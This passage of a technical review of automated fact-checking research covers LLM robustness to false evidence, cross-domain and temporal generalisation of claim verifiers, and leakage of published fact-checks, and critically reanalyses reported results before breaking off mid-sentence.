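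Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, take the editor's side. They asked seven LLMs about each claim several times without evidence and counted a model as confident if it always gave the same verdict. Where that verdict was right, they showed the model evidence that GPT-4o had falsified. Where it was wrong, they showed the true evidence. The table covers the confident verdicts only:

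| Model | Kept a right verdict against false evidence (%) | Corrected a wrong verdict given true evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.7 | 40.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 56.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6 | 29.8 |
| Phi-4 | 49.4 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.0 | 30.8 |

Mistral-7B, the seventh model, was confident about only 6% of the claims.

The second column shows that every model kept most of its confident errors when given correct evidence, which is a failure on either view of the job. Some of that evidence may not have settled the claim, but Llama3-8B followed false evidence 70% of the time and true evidence only 31% of the time.

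How to interpret the first column depends on what one wants from a model. Sun and colleagues consider a model reliable if it keeps its verdict. Schuster and colleagues replaced FEVER evidence with contrary sentences and counted a changed verdict as a success. DeepSeek-v3's 71.7% is a strength by the first standard and a serious failing by the second, so two robustness scores can rank the same models in opposite orders.

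The second, stricter standard seems right for a verifier whose users read the cited evidence. Readers can check that evidence but not the model's memory, which may be years old. Anyone can also correct faulty evidence without retraining the model. The standard still allows the verifier to use general knowledge, such as that Wimbledon is a tennis tournament, which it needs because the evidence will rarely explain such things. Training that penalizes every verdict without explicit support could also discourage inferences from this kind of knowledge.

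A model's verdict from memory is most useful as a check on its verdict from evidence, especially where poor retrieval returns evidence that lowers accuracy. Choosing between the two verdicts automatically doesn't work well yet. Sun and colleagues propose a rule that compares how stable the model's answers are with and without the evidence. When half the evidence was false, the rule was 57% to 63% accurate across six models, compared with 50% for guessing. It seems safer to record both verdicts and have a person review the claims on which they differ. This only works for events that the training data could cover, because the model's verdict from memory on later events is a guess.

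## How performance changes when the topic or domain changes

A verifier usually does worse on claims about subjects its training data didn't cover. Most of the transfer tests described so far used a single pair of datasets, such as FEVER and the Fake News Challenge, so their results may depend on quirks of that pair. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, compared many pairs. They gathered eight datasets from six domains: Wikipedia, climate, science, health, an online forum and search-engine questions. For three of these, they also made a version with a longer evidence passage, for a total of eleven. They trained RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on the others.

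### Training on one dataset and testing on the rest

The table gives macro-F1 in percent for the five datasets with three labels and short evidence. PubHealth pairs health claims with journalists' written judgements of them. The bottom row shows the score from always predicting the test set's most common label.

| Trained on | Training examples | FEVER | VitaminC | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
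|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 145,327 | 89.3 | 62.1 | 48.7 | 56.2 | 21.6 |
| VitaminC | 370,653 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 22.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | 6,140 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 62.5 | 39.4 | 8.5 |
| SciFact | 868 | 24.5 | 29.2 | 32.5 | 54.3 | 4.5 |
| PubHealth | 8,370 | 34.4 | 30.7 | 24.2 | 42.0 | 72.1 |
| One label only | – | 16.7 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

Pan and colleagues report that the best transferred model for each test set scored 20.80% lower on average than a model trained on that dataset. They don't say whether this is a relative drop or a drop in points. Their results for the eight three-label datasets give a relative drop of 20.2%, or 16.3 points, so the published figure is probably relative. But for three of the test sets, the best transferred model was trained on a version of the same dataset with longer or shorter evidence. Without those pairs, the drop is 24.5%,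 or 18.9 points.

Results also varied widely around the average. On PubHealth, every model trained on another dataset scored lower than a model that always answers "supported". Their F1 averaged 21 for supported claims and 5 for refuted ones, so they probably answered NEI most of the time, although only 4% of PubHealth's claims have that label. On SciFact, the model trained on FEVER beat the one trained on SciFact. The SciFact model had only 868 training examples and reached an F1 of 18.5 on refuted claims, so beating it doesn't show that FEVER is a good match for scientific claims.

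Pan and colleagues call claims that crowd-workers wrote from Wikipedia "artificial" and the rest "natural". Models trained on natural claims scored 72% lower, in relative terms, on artificial datasets than models trained on those datasets. The relative drop was 56% between natural datasets and 37% from artificial to natural claims. In absolute terms, models trained on natural claims lost 63 points on artificial ones, while models trained on artificial claims lost 21 points on natural ones.

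The result is surprising because researchers often criticise FEVER's claims as unrealistic. But the term "natural" applies only loosely here, since annotators wrote SciFact's claims from citing sentences and a program generated COVID-Fact's false claims. The artificial datasets with three labels are also far larger than the natural ones.

To separate the effect of dataset size from that of claim type, Pan and colleagues retrained the models on 800 examples from each dataset. The advantage of artificial claims disappeared, and they concluded that size contributes a lot to transfer. However, this comparison is weak evidence about claim type because some of the models had learned almost nothing. The FEVER model scored 16.7% on FEVER itself, the same as if it had given every claim one label, and its scores on VitaminC and PubHealth also fit that pattern.

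The full-sized datasets offer a better comparison. These macro-F1 scores cover only supported and refuted claims, but the example counts include the "not enough information" (NEI) claims that were later removed. FAVIQ contains claims made from search questions.

| Trained on | Type of claim | Training examples | Tested on Climate-FEVER | Tested on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Artificial | 370,653 | 54.6 | 69.3 |
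| FEVER | Artificial | 145,327 | 80.2 | 87.4 |
| FAVIQ | Natural | 17,008 | 60.5 | 52.6 |
| Fool Me Twice | Artificial | 10,419 | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| PubHealth | Natural | 8,370 | 61.8 | 71.0 |

Fool Me Twice is about the size of PubHealth and smaller than FAVIQ, yet it transferred better than either. It also transferred better than VitaminC, which is 36 times as large, so size alone can't explain how well a dataset transfers.

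Evidence length may partly explain why models do worse in a new domain. Fool Me Twice's evidence averages 37 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 138 for PubHealth and 305 for FAVIQ. When Pan and colleagues trained a model on FEVER with whole paragraphs as evidence, it scored 28.1% on SciFact with all three labels, half the score of the model trained on FEVER's short evidence. Longer evidence also lowered in-domain scores, by 2 points on SciFact, 4 on FEVER and 18 on Climate-FEVER. The Climate-FEVER drop is harder to interpret because joining each claim's evidence sentences into one passage also left far fewer training examples.

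Removing the NEI label raised the FEVER model's score on SciFact from 56.2% to 87.4%. Some of that rise occurs because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three. Pan and colleagues attribute the rest to the difficulty of telling refuted claims from NEI ones, and refuted was the hardest label on almost every dataset. Much of the apparent failure on scientific claims may therefore come from differences in how the datasets distinguish refuted from NEI.

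### Whole systems on four datasets

Pan and colleagues supplied the evidence, so their results don't cover retrieval. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested both stages on four datasets:

| Dataset | Claims | Collection searched for evidence | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Political and social-media claims from fact-checking sites | 32,818 web documents | 4 |
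| SciFact | Biomedical claims written by experts | 5,183 abstracts | 3 |
| ClimateCheck | Social-media claims about climate | 394,269 abstracts | 3 |
| Climate-FEVER | Real claims about climate from the internet | 5,240 Wikipedia passages | 4 |

The fourth label is for conflicting evidence. AVeriTeC's annotators recorded evidence as questions and answers. In Climate-FEVER, a search program picked the five Wikipedia sentences most relevant to each claim, and annotators labelled each sentence separately.

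Usmanova and colleagues compared nine models. Two of them apply logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to word counts weighted by TF-IDF or BM25, which give rare words more weight. Longformer is a language model for long texts, and DistilRoBERTa is a compact RoBERTa. SANCTUARY and AIC CTU took second and first place in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The ninth model picks labels at random. The table gives macro-F1 in percent:

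| Model | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | None | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | None | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| BM25, logistic regression | None | 32.2 | 42.3 | 56.9 | 38.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa | None | 37.4 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 32.3 |
| Longformer | None | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 28.6 | 38.7 | 46.5 | 30.1 |
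| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieved | 39.5 | 41.1 | 28.1 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Retrieved | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | Retrieved | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | Retrieved | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

SANCTUARY, which its developers entered in a competition on AVeriTeC, scored 0.700 on SciFact and 0.315 on ClimateCheck. Both datasets were new to it, so the gap shows how widely one system's score can vary between unfamiliar datasets, rather than a drop from familiar to unfamiliar data.

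The size of the fall is uncertain too. Usmanova and colleagues also report SANCTUARY's F1 on ClimateCheck for each label: 0.71 for supported, 0.45 for refuted and 0.37 for NEI. These scores average 0.51, not 0.315, and using that average would halve the fall. The label averages match the overall scores for SANCTUARY on SciFact and AVeriTeC, but not for any of the evidence-based results on ClimateCheck. For Llama 70B, the label scores average 0.50 with retrieved evidence and 0.45 without it, so by this measure the evidence helped.

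The ranking of the two competition systems depends on the measure. On AVeriTeC, AIC CTU leads by 0.536 to 0.220 on the competition's official score, which takes the retrieved evidence into account, but SANCTUARY leads by 70.9% to 60.6% on accuracy. Usmanova and colleagues include no majority-class baseline, but nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are labelled "refuted". If the test set has a similar mix, always answering "refuted" would be about as accurate as AIC CTU.

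### Scores without evidence

Using only the claim, the TF-IDF model beat random labels by 6.5 points of macro-F1 on SciFact, 13.7 on AVeriTeC, 15.0 on Climate-FEVER and 26.7 on ClimateCheck. On ClimateCheck, it also beat every system that used evidence. Usmanova and colleagues take this as a sign that ClimateCheck's claims contain clues to their labels.

However, the comparison is uneven because the claim-only classifiers were trained on each dataset's own claims, while the Llama models had no such training and the competition systems came from elsewhere. No classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on another, so the classifiers' scores measure how predictable each dataset is rather than how well the classifiers transfer.

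Repeated claims may also have inflated the scores. Usmanova and colleagues count 7,675 claims in Climate-FEVER, exactly five times the 1,535 that Pan and colleagues count, so each "claim" is probably a claim paired with one of its five evidence sentences. If a random split put the same claim in both the training and test sets, a claim-only model could partly rely on having seen it. Usmanova and colleagues say they removed duplicate claims, but that seems inconsistent with a total of 7,675. It's worth checking ClimateCheck for repeated claims before attributing its high claim-only scores to wording.

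### When evidence lowers the score

Usmanova and colleagues ran the Llama models with and without retrieved evidence, and then with gold evidence. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points:

| Change | Model | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no evidence to retrieved | Llama 8B | +21.6 | +0.3 | −24.4 | +3.9 |
| From no evidence to retrieved | Llama 70B | +6.8 | +0.3 | −19.4 | +20.1 |
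| From retrieved to gold | Llama 8B | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
| From retrieved to gold | Llama 70B | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |

Gold evidence improved accuracy by 14 to 22 points, and Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. ClimateCheck's claims share few words with the relevant abstracts, and the best system found only 12% of them in its top five results, compared with 73% on SciFact.

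But poor retrieval can't explain the whole drop on ClimateCheck. Gold evidence raised scores by 14 or 15 points, less than the 19 to 24 that the models had lost. Even with the right abstracts, the models would score about 4 to 10 points lower than with no evidence. They may have trouble matching slang to scientific prose, or their answers without evidence may benefit from what they memorised in training.

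A test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, points to a further explanation. It used 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 from ClimateCheck:

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Accuracy, AVeriTeC (%) | Accuracy, ClimateCheck (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| Retrieved in one search | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Retrieved, with a second search if needed | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Gold | 87.3 | 70.9 |

Opus lost 43 points on AVeriTeC when given retrieved evidence, whereas both Llama models gained. The scoring keeps the original labels, so a justified "not enough information" answer counts as an error. Opus may have given that answer more often than Llama because it followed the evidence more closely, which the distribution of its answers would show. On ClimateCheck, the scores with gold evidence and with no evidence differ by a single claim.

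### Why the four datasets can't isolate topic

The four datasets differ in topic, style, the size of the collection to search and the number of labels, so a lower score on one can't be attributed to any single difference. ClimateCheck and Climate-FEVER share a topic, but ClimateCheck has social-media language and scientific abstracts, while Climate-FEVER has Wikipedia sentences and an extra label. Usmanova and colleagues looked for climate claims within AVeriTeC, where everything except the topic would stay the same, but found only six.

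Datasets may also differ in the reasoning they require. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write out the reasoning behind 24,000 examples from nine datasets. Most examples required only finding a statement in the evidence, but in some datasets about half required information from several places. A small verifier's typical mistakes also varied by domain. It was misled by words shared by the claim and the evidence on general claims, was too cautious on scientific claims, and made arithmetic errors on mathematical claims.

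Small differences in scores are hard to interpret when some labels may be wrong. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, review 40 errors. Both judged 38% of these to be annotation mistakes or debatable cases, though they agreed on only 72% of the errors. The researchers therefore treat differences below about 5 points as unreliable. Forty errors from four datasets are too few to establish that threshold, but sampling error supports similar caution, since an accuracy of 50% on 300 test claims has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way.

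### Adapting a verifier to a new domain

Labelling a few examples from the new domain can help a great deal. Pan and colleagues trained their FEVER model further on 150 examples from each target dataset, 50 per label. Its macro-F1 rose from 56.2% to 76.4% on SciFact and from 21.6% to 40.9% on PubHealth, but only from 48.7% to 51.8% on Climate-FEVER. On PubHealth, training on the 150 examples alone gave 43.6%, slightly more than any model first trained on another dataset, although the paper says that starting from another dataset always worked better.

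Pre-training on domain text needs no labels. Pan and colleagues replaced BERT with BioBERT, which is pre-trained on biology papers, and SciBERT, which is pre-trained on scientific papers more broadly. Average macro-F1 on the climate, science and health datasets rose from 29.2% with BERT to 35.4% with BioBERT and 32.9% with SciBERT (relative gains of 21.39% and 12.69%). However, BioBERT did slightly worse than BERT when trained on FEVER's short evidence and tested on SciFact, the dataset closest to BioBERT's pre-training. RoBERTa, a larger model with no domain-specific pre-training, averaged slightly higher than BioBERT in the same tests, at 36.0%.

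Karisani and Ji (2024), in *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set*, adapt both the retriever and the verifier with unlabelled text from the new topic. Their retriever turns claims and documents into vectors (lists of numbers) and looks for documents whose vectors fit the claim's. They adapt it as follows:

1. Train the claim encoder *f*<sub>s</sub> and a document encoder on labelled data from the old topic.
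2. Copy the claim encoder to make *f*<sub>t</sub>, which will handle the new topic.
3. Train a discriminator *g* to estimate the probability that a vector comes from an old claim *c*<sub>s</sub> and not a new one *c*<sub>t</sub>. Its loss is −ln *g*(*f*<sub>s</sub>(*c*<sub>s</sub>)) − ln(1 − *g*(*f*<sub>t</sub>(*c*<sub>t</sub>))).
4. Train *f*<sub>t</sub> to mislead the discriminator, with the loss −ln *g*(*f*<sub>t</sub>(*c*<sub>t</sub>)). Repeat the procedure for the document encoder.

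If the discriminator gives a new claim a 0.2 probability of being old, the encoder's loss is 1.61. If training makes the claim's vector more like those of old claims and the probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The paper prints the encoder's loss without the minus sign, and minimising that version would train the encoder in the wrong direction.

Karisani and Ji's verifier reads each claim and its evidence in both orders so that it doesn't depend on the order. Another loss term reduces the statistical difference between its vectors for old and new topics. Reversing a pair can change whether the evidence supports the claim, although Karisani and Ji argue that reversal is always valid in fact-checking. For example, evidence that someone visited London supports the claim that they visited the United Kingdom, but not the reverse. A verifier that can't tell which text is the claim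 could confuse these two cases.

Karisani and Ji used an automatic classifier to divide claims from MultiFC and Snopes into topics. Splitting one dataset by topic keeps the source and label definitions the same, so it isolates the effect of topic better than comparing separate datasets does. The labels are crude, however, because every MultiFC claim with a verdict other than "true" counts as refuted, presumably including claims rated "mostly true".

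The full method raised average macro-F1 from 59.5% to 61.8% on MultiFC and from 38.7% to 43.7% on Snopes. Against the best other adaptation methods, it gained less than 2 points. Removing one part at a time shows where the improvement came from:

| Version | MultiFC, politics to sensitive subjects | Snopes, news to general |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.5 | 39.1 |
| Full method | 64.3 | 43.5 |
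| Without the retriever changes | 64.0 | 43.2 |
| Without the verifier changes | 63.2 | 40.4 |
| Without extra weight for top results | 63.6 | 41.3 |

The adversarial retriever clearly improved the search results but raised verdict scores by only 0.3 points. Reading pairs in both orders helped a little more, adding 0.5 points on MultiFC and 1.4 on Snopes in separate tests where the verifier was given all the relevant evidence.

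### Training claims for the new domain

Another approach is to train the verifier on claims that resemble those it will face. *FAVIQ* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2022) builds its claims from ambiguous questions that people typed into Google. Someone who asks when the first *Fast and Furious* film was "created" could mean its filming in 2000 or its release in 2001. Swapping the two answers gives the false claim that it was filmed in 2001, a mistake a person might make.

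Park and colleagues report that training on FAVIQ, a dataset of 188,000 claims, raised accuracy on professional fact-checkers' claims by up to 17 points over training on FEVER or the target data alone. Many of FAVIQ's claims were made by combining unambiguous questions with a model's wrong answers. Its phrases are much less strongly associated with the labels than FEVER's, as measured by local mutual information, and a model with no background knowledge did only slightly better than guessing.

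That is a best case, and Pan and colleagues' results are much less favourable. In their two-label tests, models trained on FAVIQ did worse than models trained on FEVER with short evidence on all four of the climate, science, health and forum datasets they used. Their FAVIQ training data included only the 17,008 claims from ambiguous questions, paired with long passages, so the test may understate how well the full dataset transfers. Still, the results show that realistic claims with few artefacts aren't enough for good transfer.

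Language models can also write claims for a domain that has no labelled data. Pan and colleagues trained BART to generate claims from evidence in the target datasets. They report that training on these claims raised the average score by 10.8 points over training on FEVER, a relative gain of 24.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from PubHealth, where the score rose from 21.6% to 69.8%. The average gain on the other four test sets was 1.4 points. About 30% of the generated claims had the wrong label. After fine-tuning on 150 real examples, the FEVER model scored 17 points higher on SciFact.

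Zhao and Flanigan (2025), in *SYNTHVERIFY*, generate the evidence as well. GPT-4o-mini lists knowledge domains and their typical difficulties, plans and writes a passage for each, and then writes supported, refuted and NEI claims about the passage. Zhao and Flanigan report that training on this data raised Llama-3-8B's balanced accuracy (the average recall over the labels) by 20.1 points across eight datasets. Without this training, the model scored 39.8%, almost exactly what it would get by always giving the same label, so much of the gain may come from learning to use all the labels.

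Their comparison with FEVER training is more useful:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | COVID-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.5 |
| FEVER | 40.3 | 43.8 | 61.0 |
| FEVER and synthetic data | 50.4 | 58.6 | 67.0 |

Adding the synthetic data to FEVER training raised scores by 6 to 15 points, but by only 2 to 4 points for a smaller Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In a sample of 50 generated examples, 79.6% of the labels matched the majority view of three annotators. One likely source of errors is the method for writing NEI claims, which makes a supported claim vaguer, for example by changing "a 70% reduction" in hospitalisation to "a significant reduction". Evidence of a 70% reduction would normally support the vaguer claim too.

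### Running a cross-domain test

These studies suggest a procedure for testing whether a verifier works in a new domain:

1. **Decide what is changing.** To measure the effect of topic, split one dataset by topic. To test general robustness, choose datasets that differ in several ways, and don't attribute a drop to topic alone. *DecomposeRL* (2026) counts a test set as out-of-domain only if it shares no source corpus with the training data, which is a sensible minimum. Keep every copy of a claim on the same side of the split.

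2. **Map the labels before testing.** Write down how each label translates, including "conflicting evidence", and apply the rule to some examples by hand. Report results with and without NEI, since datasets draw that line differently. Check that NEI claims have evidence of the same kind and length as the others.

3. **Score models that can't verify anything.** Include the majority-class answer and two claim-only models, one trained on the new dataset and the other on the old one. If the second also does well on the new dataset, some of the same cues work in both.

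4. **Separate gold evidence from retrieved evidence.** The score with gold evidence measures the verifier, and the fall with retrieved evidence shows what the search costs. For a sample of claims, have a person label what the retrieved text actually supports, so that a justified NEI doesn't count as a mistake. REAL's 10-point loss against ordinary fine-tuning on Climate-FEVER shows why this sample should include cases with limited evidence.

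5. **Test in both directions.** Compare the transferred model with one trained on the test dataset, as the transfer between SciFact and HealthVer in Kumar required, and use equally large training sets where possible. In Pan and colleagues' results, the FEVER model scored 2 points above the SciFact model on SciFact, which suggests no domain gap at all. In the other direction, the SciFact model scored 65 points below the FEVER model on FEVER.

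6. **Report enough to interpret small differences.** Give the F1 for each label, repeat the training several times and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two models on the same claims. Have people check a sample of the correct answers as well as the errors, because a wrong label can also make a bad verdict look right.

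## How performance changes with time

Developers train a verifier on past claims and then use it on later ones. Three things can change between training and use, and each causes different failures.

- **People and events in the news.** A model may have learned that posts about a certain politician are usually true, which can stop being so after the next election.
- **The facts.** A correct claim can become false, as the one about Simona Halep and Wimbledon did. A verifier that follows its evidence can cope with this if someone updates the evidence, which is the ability that VitaminC's Wikipedia revisions test.
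- **What a language model has already seen.** An LLM may have read a claim from 2022 in training, along with the article that debunked it. It can't have read next month's.

### Random and chronological splits

Researchers often split a dataset into training and test examples at random. If the dataset contains 50 posts about one shooting, most will end up in the training set and the rest in the test set, so the model is tested on an event it was trained on. In use, the model has to classify posts about new events that nobody has labelled yet.

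A chronological split orders the examples by date and uses the earliest 70% for training, the next 10% for choosing settings and the latest 20% for testing. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) compares this with random splitting on four collections of social-media posts, where the task is to separate rumours from other posts. The models receive only the post, so they correspond to claim-only models rather than to verifiers, which also receive evidence.

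In two of the collections, Twitter 16 and Weibo, the rumours and the other posts come from different periods, so a single cut-off date would have left only one label in the test set. Mu and colleagues therefore also sorted the posts under each label by date and split them separately, then merged the parts. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for this version of the chronological split. The logistic regression model uses word counts.

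| Dataset | Posts | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, chronological | BERT, random | BERT, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 742 | 85.0 | 41.4 | 87.9 | 52.8 |
| Twitter 16 | 410 | 89.3 | 48.7 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 5,802 | 80.9 | 63.5 | 84.8 | 75.7 |
| Weibo | 4,664 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 91.2 | 87.5 |

BERT lost 35 and 44 points on the two Twitter collections. Its average recall there was 56% and 54%, and guessing gives 50%, so it had learned almost nothing that applied to later posts. It lost 9 points on PHEME and 4 on Weibo. Mu and colleagues suggest that small datasets suffer more, but there are only four collections and they also differ in language and subject, so the results can't establish that.

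Near-copies are one obvious suspect. With a random split, between 14% and 31% of the test posts were within 20 character edits of a training post, and BERT labelled nearly all of them correctly. But the published counts also allow one to leave the near-copies out and recalculate BERT's accuracy:

| Dataset | Random split (%) | Random split without near-copies (%) | Chronological split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
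| Twitter 15 | 91.9 | 89.5 | 57.4 |
| Twitter 16 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 58.5 |
| PHEME | 87.1 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
| Weibo | 93.0 | 92.4 | 89.4 |

Near-copies account for 1 or 2 points of the gap. The rest probably comes from differently worded posts about the same events, so removing duplicates doesn't make a random split reliable.

It is less clear that time itself causes the drop. Mu and colleagues also trained models on eight of the nine news events in PHEME and tested them on the ninth, whatever its date. BERT scored 70.7% in that test, a little below its chronological score, which suggests that an unfamiliar event is enough to cause the drop. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) describes a useful control, a backward split in which models are trained on the newest posts and tested on the oldest. If a model does as badly on the backward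 split as on the forward one, the drop comes from the change in events, not the direction of time.

The direction of the shift in time does seem to matter for text in general. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pre-trained small language models on web text from single years and found that performance fell more when the models were tested on text from a later year than on text from an earlier one.

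### A second model that sees only the names

In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for one cause of the drop, which is that the link between names and labels changes over time. (A different team developed RACE.) Their method detects fake news from the text of a post alone, without reading evidence, so it is not fact verification. Its output is closer to a guess based on style and subject than to a verdict.

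Their main example is Donald Trump. In their data from Weibo, a Chinese social network, 97% of the items from 2010 to 2017 that mention him are real, but only 33% of those from 2018 are. The first figure is based on only 29 items. The changes are smaller but still substantial where the counts are larger. For example, the share of items mentioning Beijing that are fake fell from 51% of 543 to 32% of 197.

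The method trains two models together:

1. A program extracts the names of people, places and organisations from each post.
2. An entity model reads only the list of names and gives a raw score *r*<sub>E</sub>, which is positive if it leans towards fake and negative if it leans towards real.
3. The main detector reads the whole post and gives its own score *r*<sub>P</sub>.
4. The method combines the scores as 0.8*r*<sub>P</sub> + 0.2*r*<sub>E</sub> and converts the result to a probability that the post is fake.
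5. The loss is the cross-entropy of the combined prediction plus 0.2 times the cross-entropy of the entity model's own prediction. The second part makes the entity model learn whatever the names reveal.
6. After training, the developers discard the entity model and use the detector's score alone.

Suppose that a training post mentions Trump, and the entity model has learned to associate him with real news, so *r*<sub>E</sub> is −3. The detector gives 0.5. The combined score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, a 45% probability of fake. Without the names (*r*<sub>E</sub> = 0), it would be 0.4, or 60%. Training pushes the detector in proportion to the gap between this probability and the right answer:

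| Correct label | Push with *r*<sub>E</sub> = 0 | Push with *r*<sub>E</sub> = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Fake | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The name makes the detector learn less from the real post and more from the fake one. This is similar to product of experts, except that the weak model here reads only names instead of the whole claim.

Zhu and colleagues trained on Weibo posts from 2010 to 2017 and tested on posts from 2018. They did the same with GossipCop, a set of English celebrity news, using items from 2000 to 2017 for training. They added the entity model to five detectors, including BERT, an older recurrent network (BiGRU) and a model designed to ignore details of particular events (EANN). MDFEND combines several specialised networks, and BERT-Emo adds features for emotion. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, averaged over ten runs:

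| Detector | Weibo, alone | Weibo, with entity model | GossipCop, alone | GossipCop, with entity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 71.7 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| EANN | 71.6 | 73.7 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| MDFEND | 70.5 | 73.1 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| BERT | 76.0 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| BERT-Emo | 75.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 80.1 |

The method improved results in all ten comparisons, but the gains were modest, at 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and at most 1.1 on GossipCop. The abstract's claim that the method can "largely improve" detectors is too strong. On ten months of 2021 data from the team's own detection service, where real items outnumbered fake ones by 40 to 1, macro-F1 rose 0.6% to 2.6% in relative terms. The team couldn't publish the absolute scores.

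The offline test is also a little easier than real use. Zhu and colleagues decided when to stop training using validation data also from 2018, which a developer in 2017 would not have had. They didn't test the detectors on held-out posts from the training years, so their results don't show how much performance fell over time or how much of that drop the method recovered.

The paper doesn't compare the method with masking, so it remains unclear whether a separate entity model works better than replacing every name with a tag. It does use masking as an extra, hiding or deleting words or names in the training posts at random with a probability of 10%, but never tests this alone. Some of the gain may come from this masking if the plain detectors were trained without it. It is also unclear whether a separate entity model would help a verifier that reads evidence.

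### Eighteen years of PolitiFact claims

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 LLMs year by year on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's verdict on its six-point scale, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that they lacked information. Scores were largely stable from year to year.

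Without added context, most of the models were stable, but at a low level. DeepSeek-V3 had a macro-F1 of 0.25 and an accuracy of 26%, whereas always answering "false" would have been right 31% of the time. Most of the claims were also old enough that the models could have seen them in training, so the yearly scores are weak evidence of how the models perform on claims that appear after training ends.

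Adding what DeVerna and colleagues call curated context raised DeepSeek-V3's macro-F1 to 0.89. They built this context in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 summarised PolitiFact's article about each claim in the archive.
2. A program added PolitiFact's verdict to the end of the summary.
3. For each test claim, a search returned the three, six or nine most similar of the 24,451 summaries.

For 98% of claims, the top six summaries included the summary of the article about the test claim itself, so the model was given the correct answer, labelled as PolitiFact's verdict. With six summaries, DeepSeek-V3 was 85% accurate, so it got at least 13% of all claims wrong despite having been given the verdict.

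DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited by their access to information and not by how they reason over it. The experiment can't show that reasoning isn't a limit, because finding a printed verdict takes very little reasoning. It does support using LLMs to look up existing fact-checks. Old claims often come back, and such a system can deal with these well. A claim that nobody has checked has no article or verdict to look up, and DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test newly emerging claims.

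Published fact-checks can also leak into a test through web search. GPT-4o scored 0.26 without search, while the version with search scored 0.76 and linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. An experiment meant to predict performance on new claims has to exclude the fact-check, copies of it and anything else published after the claim from the search results.

### Claims from after the training cutoff

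To rule out memory, researchers usually test a model only on claims published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) reports no sudden fall in accuracy after the official cutoffs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and suggests that later training on human feedback may have extended their knowledge. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) does report a drop for claims published after the cutoff.

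VeriTaS contains 25,000 claims in 54 languages, many with images or videos, and its developers plan to add new ones every quarter until at least the end of 2028. Fact-checkers rarely write about accurate claims, and only about 0.3% of the articles yielded one, so the developers used language models to turn false claims into corrected versions. Language models also reword the other claims, which should make the two kinds harder to tell apart by style, but a claim-only test would still be worth running on each new release.

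A recent date doesn't guarantee that a claim is new to a model. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collects 901 claims that fact-checkers published between October and December 2025. One is that Barron Trump announced a run for the Senate in 2028. No model could have read it before, but anyone who knows that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30 can reject it. Another claim, from December 2025, concerns an event from 2022, when an English town cancelled its fireworks for the sake of a walrus.

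To estimate how common such claims are, they asked each LLM to write a fact-checking article from memory. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the factual statements from that article and the professional one, and a program paired statements across the two articles to maximise their total similarity. The score is that total divided by the number of statements in the professional article. If the professional article contains three statements and their matches have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 1.9/3, or 0.63. They flagged a claim as potentially known if it passed a threshold on three measures of similarity, one based on shared words and two on meaning.

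They then ran each LLM as a fact-checking agent with web search and compared its macro-F1, in percent, on the two groups:

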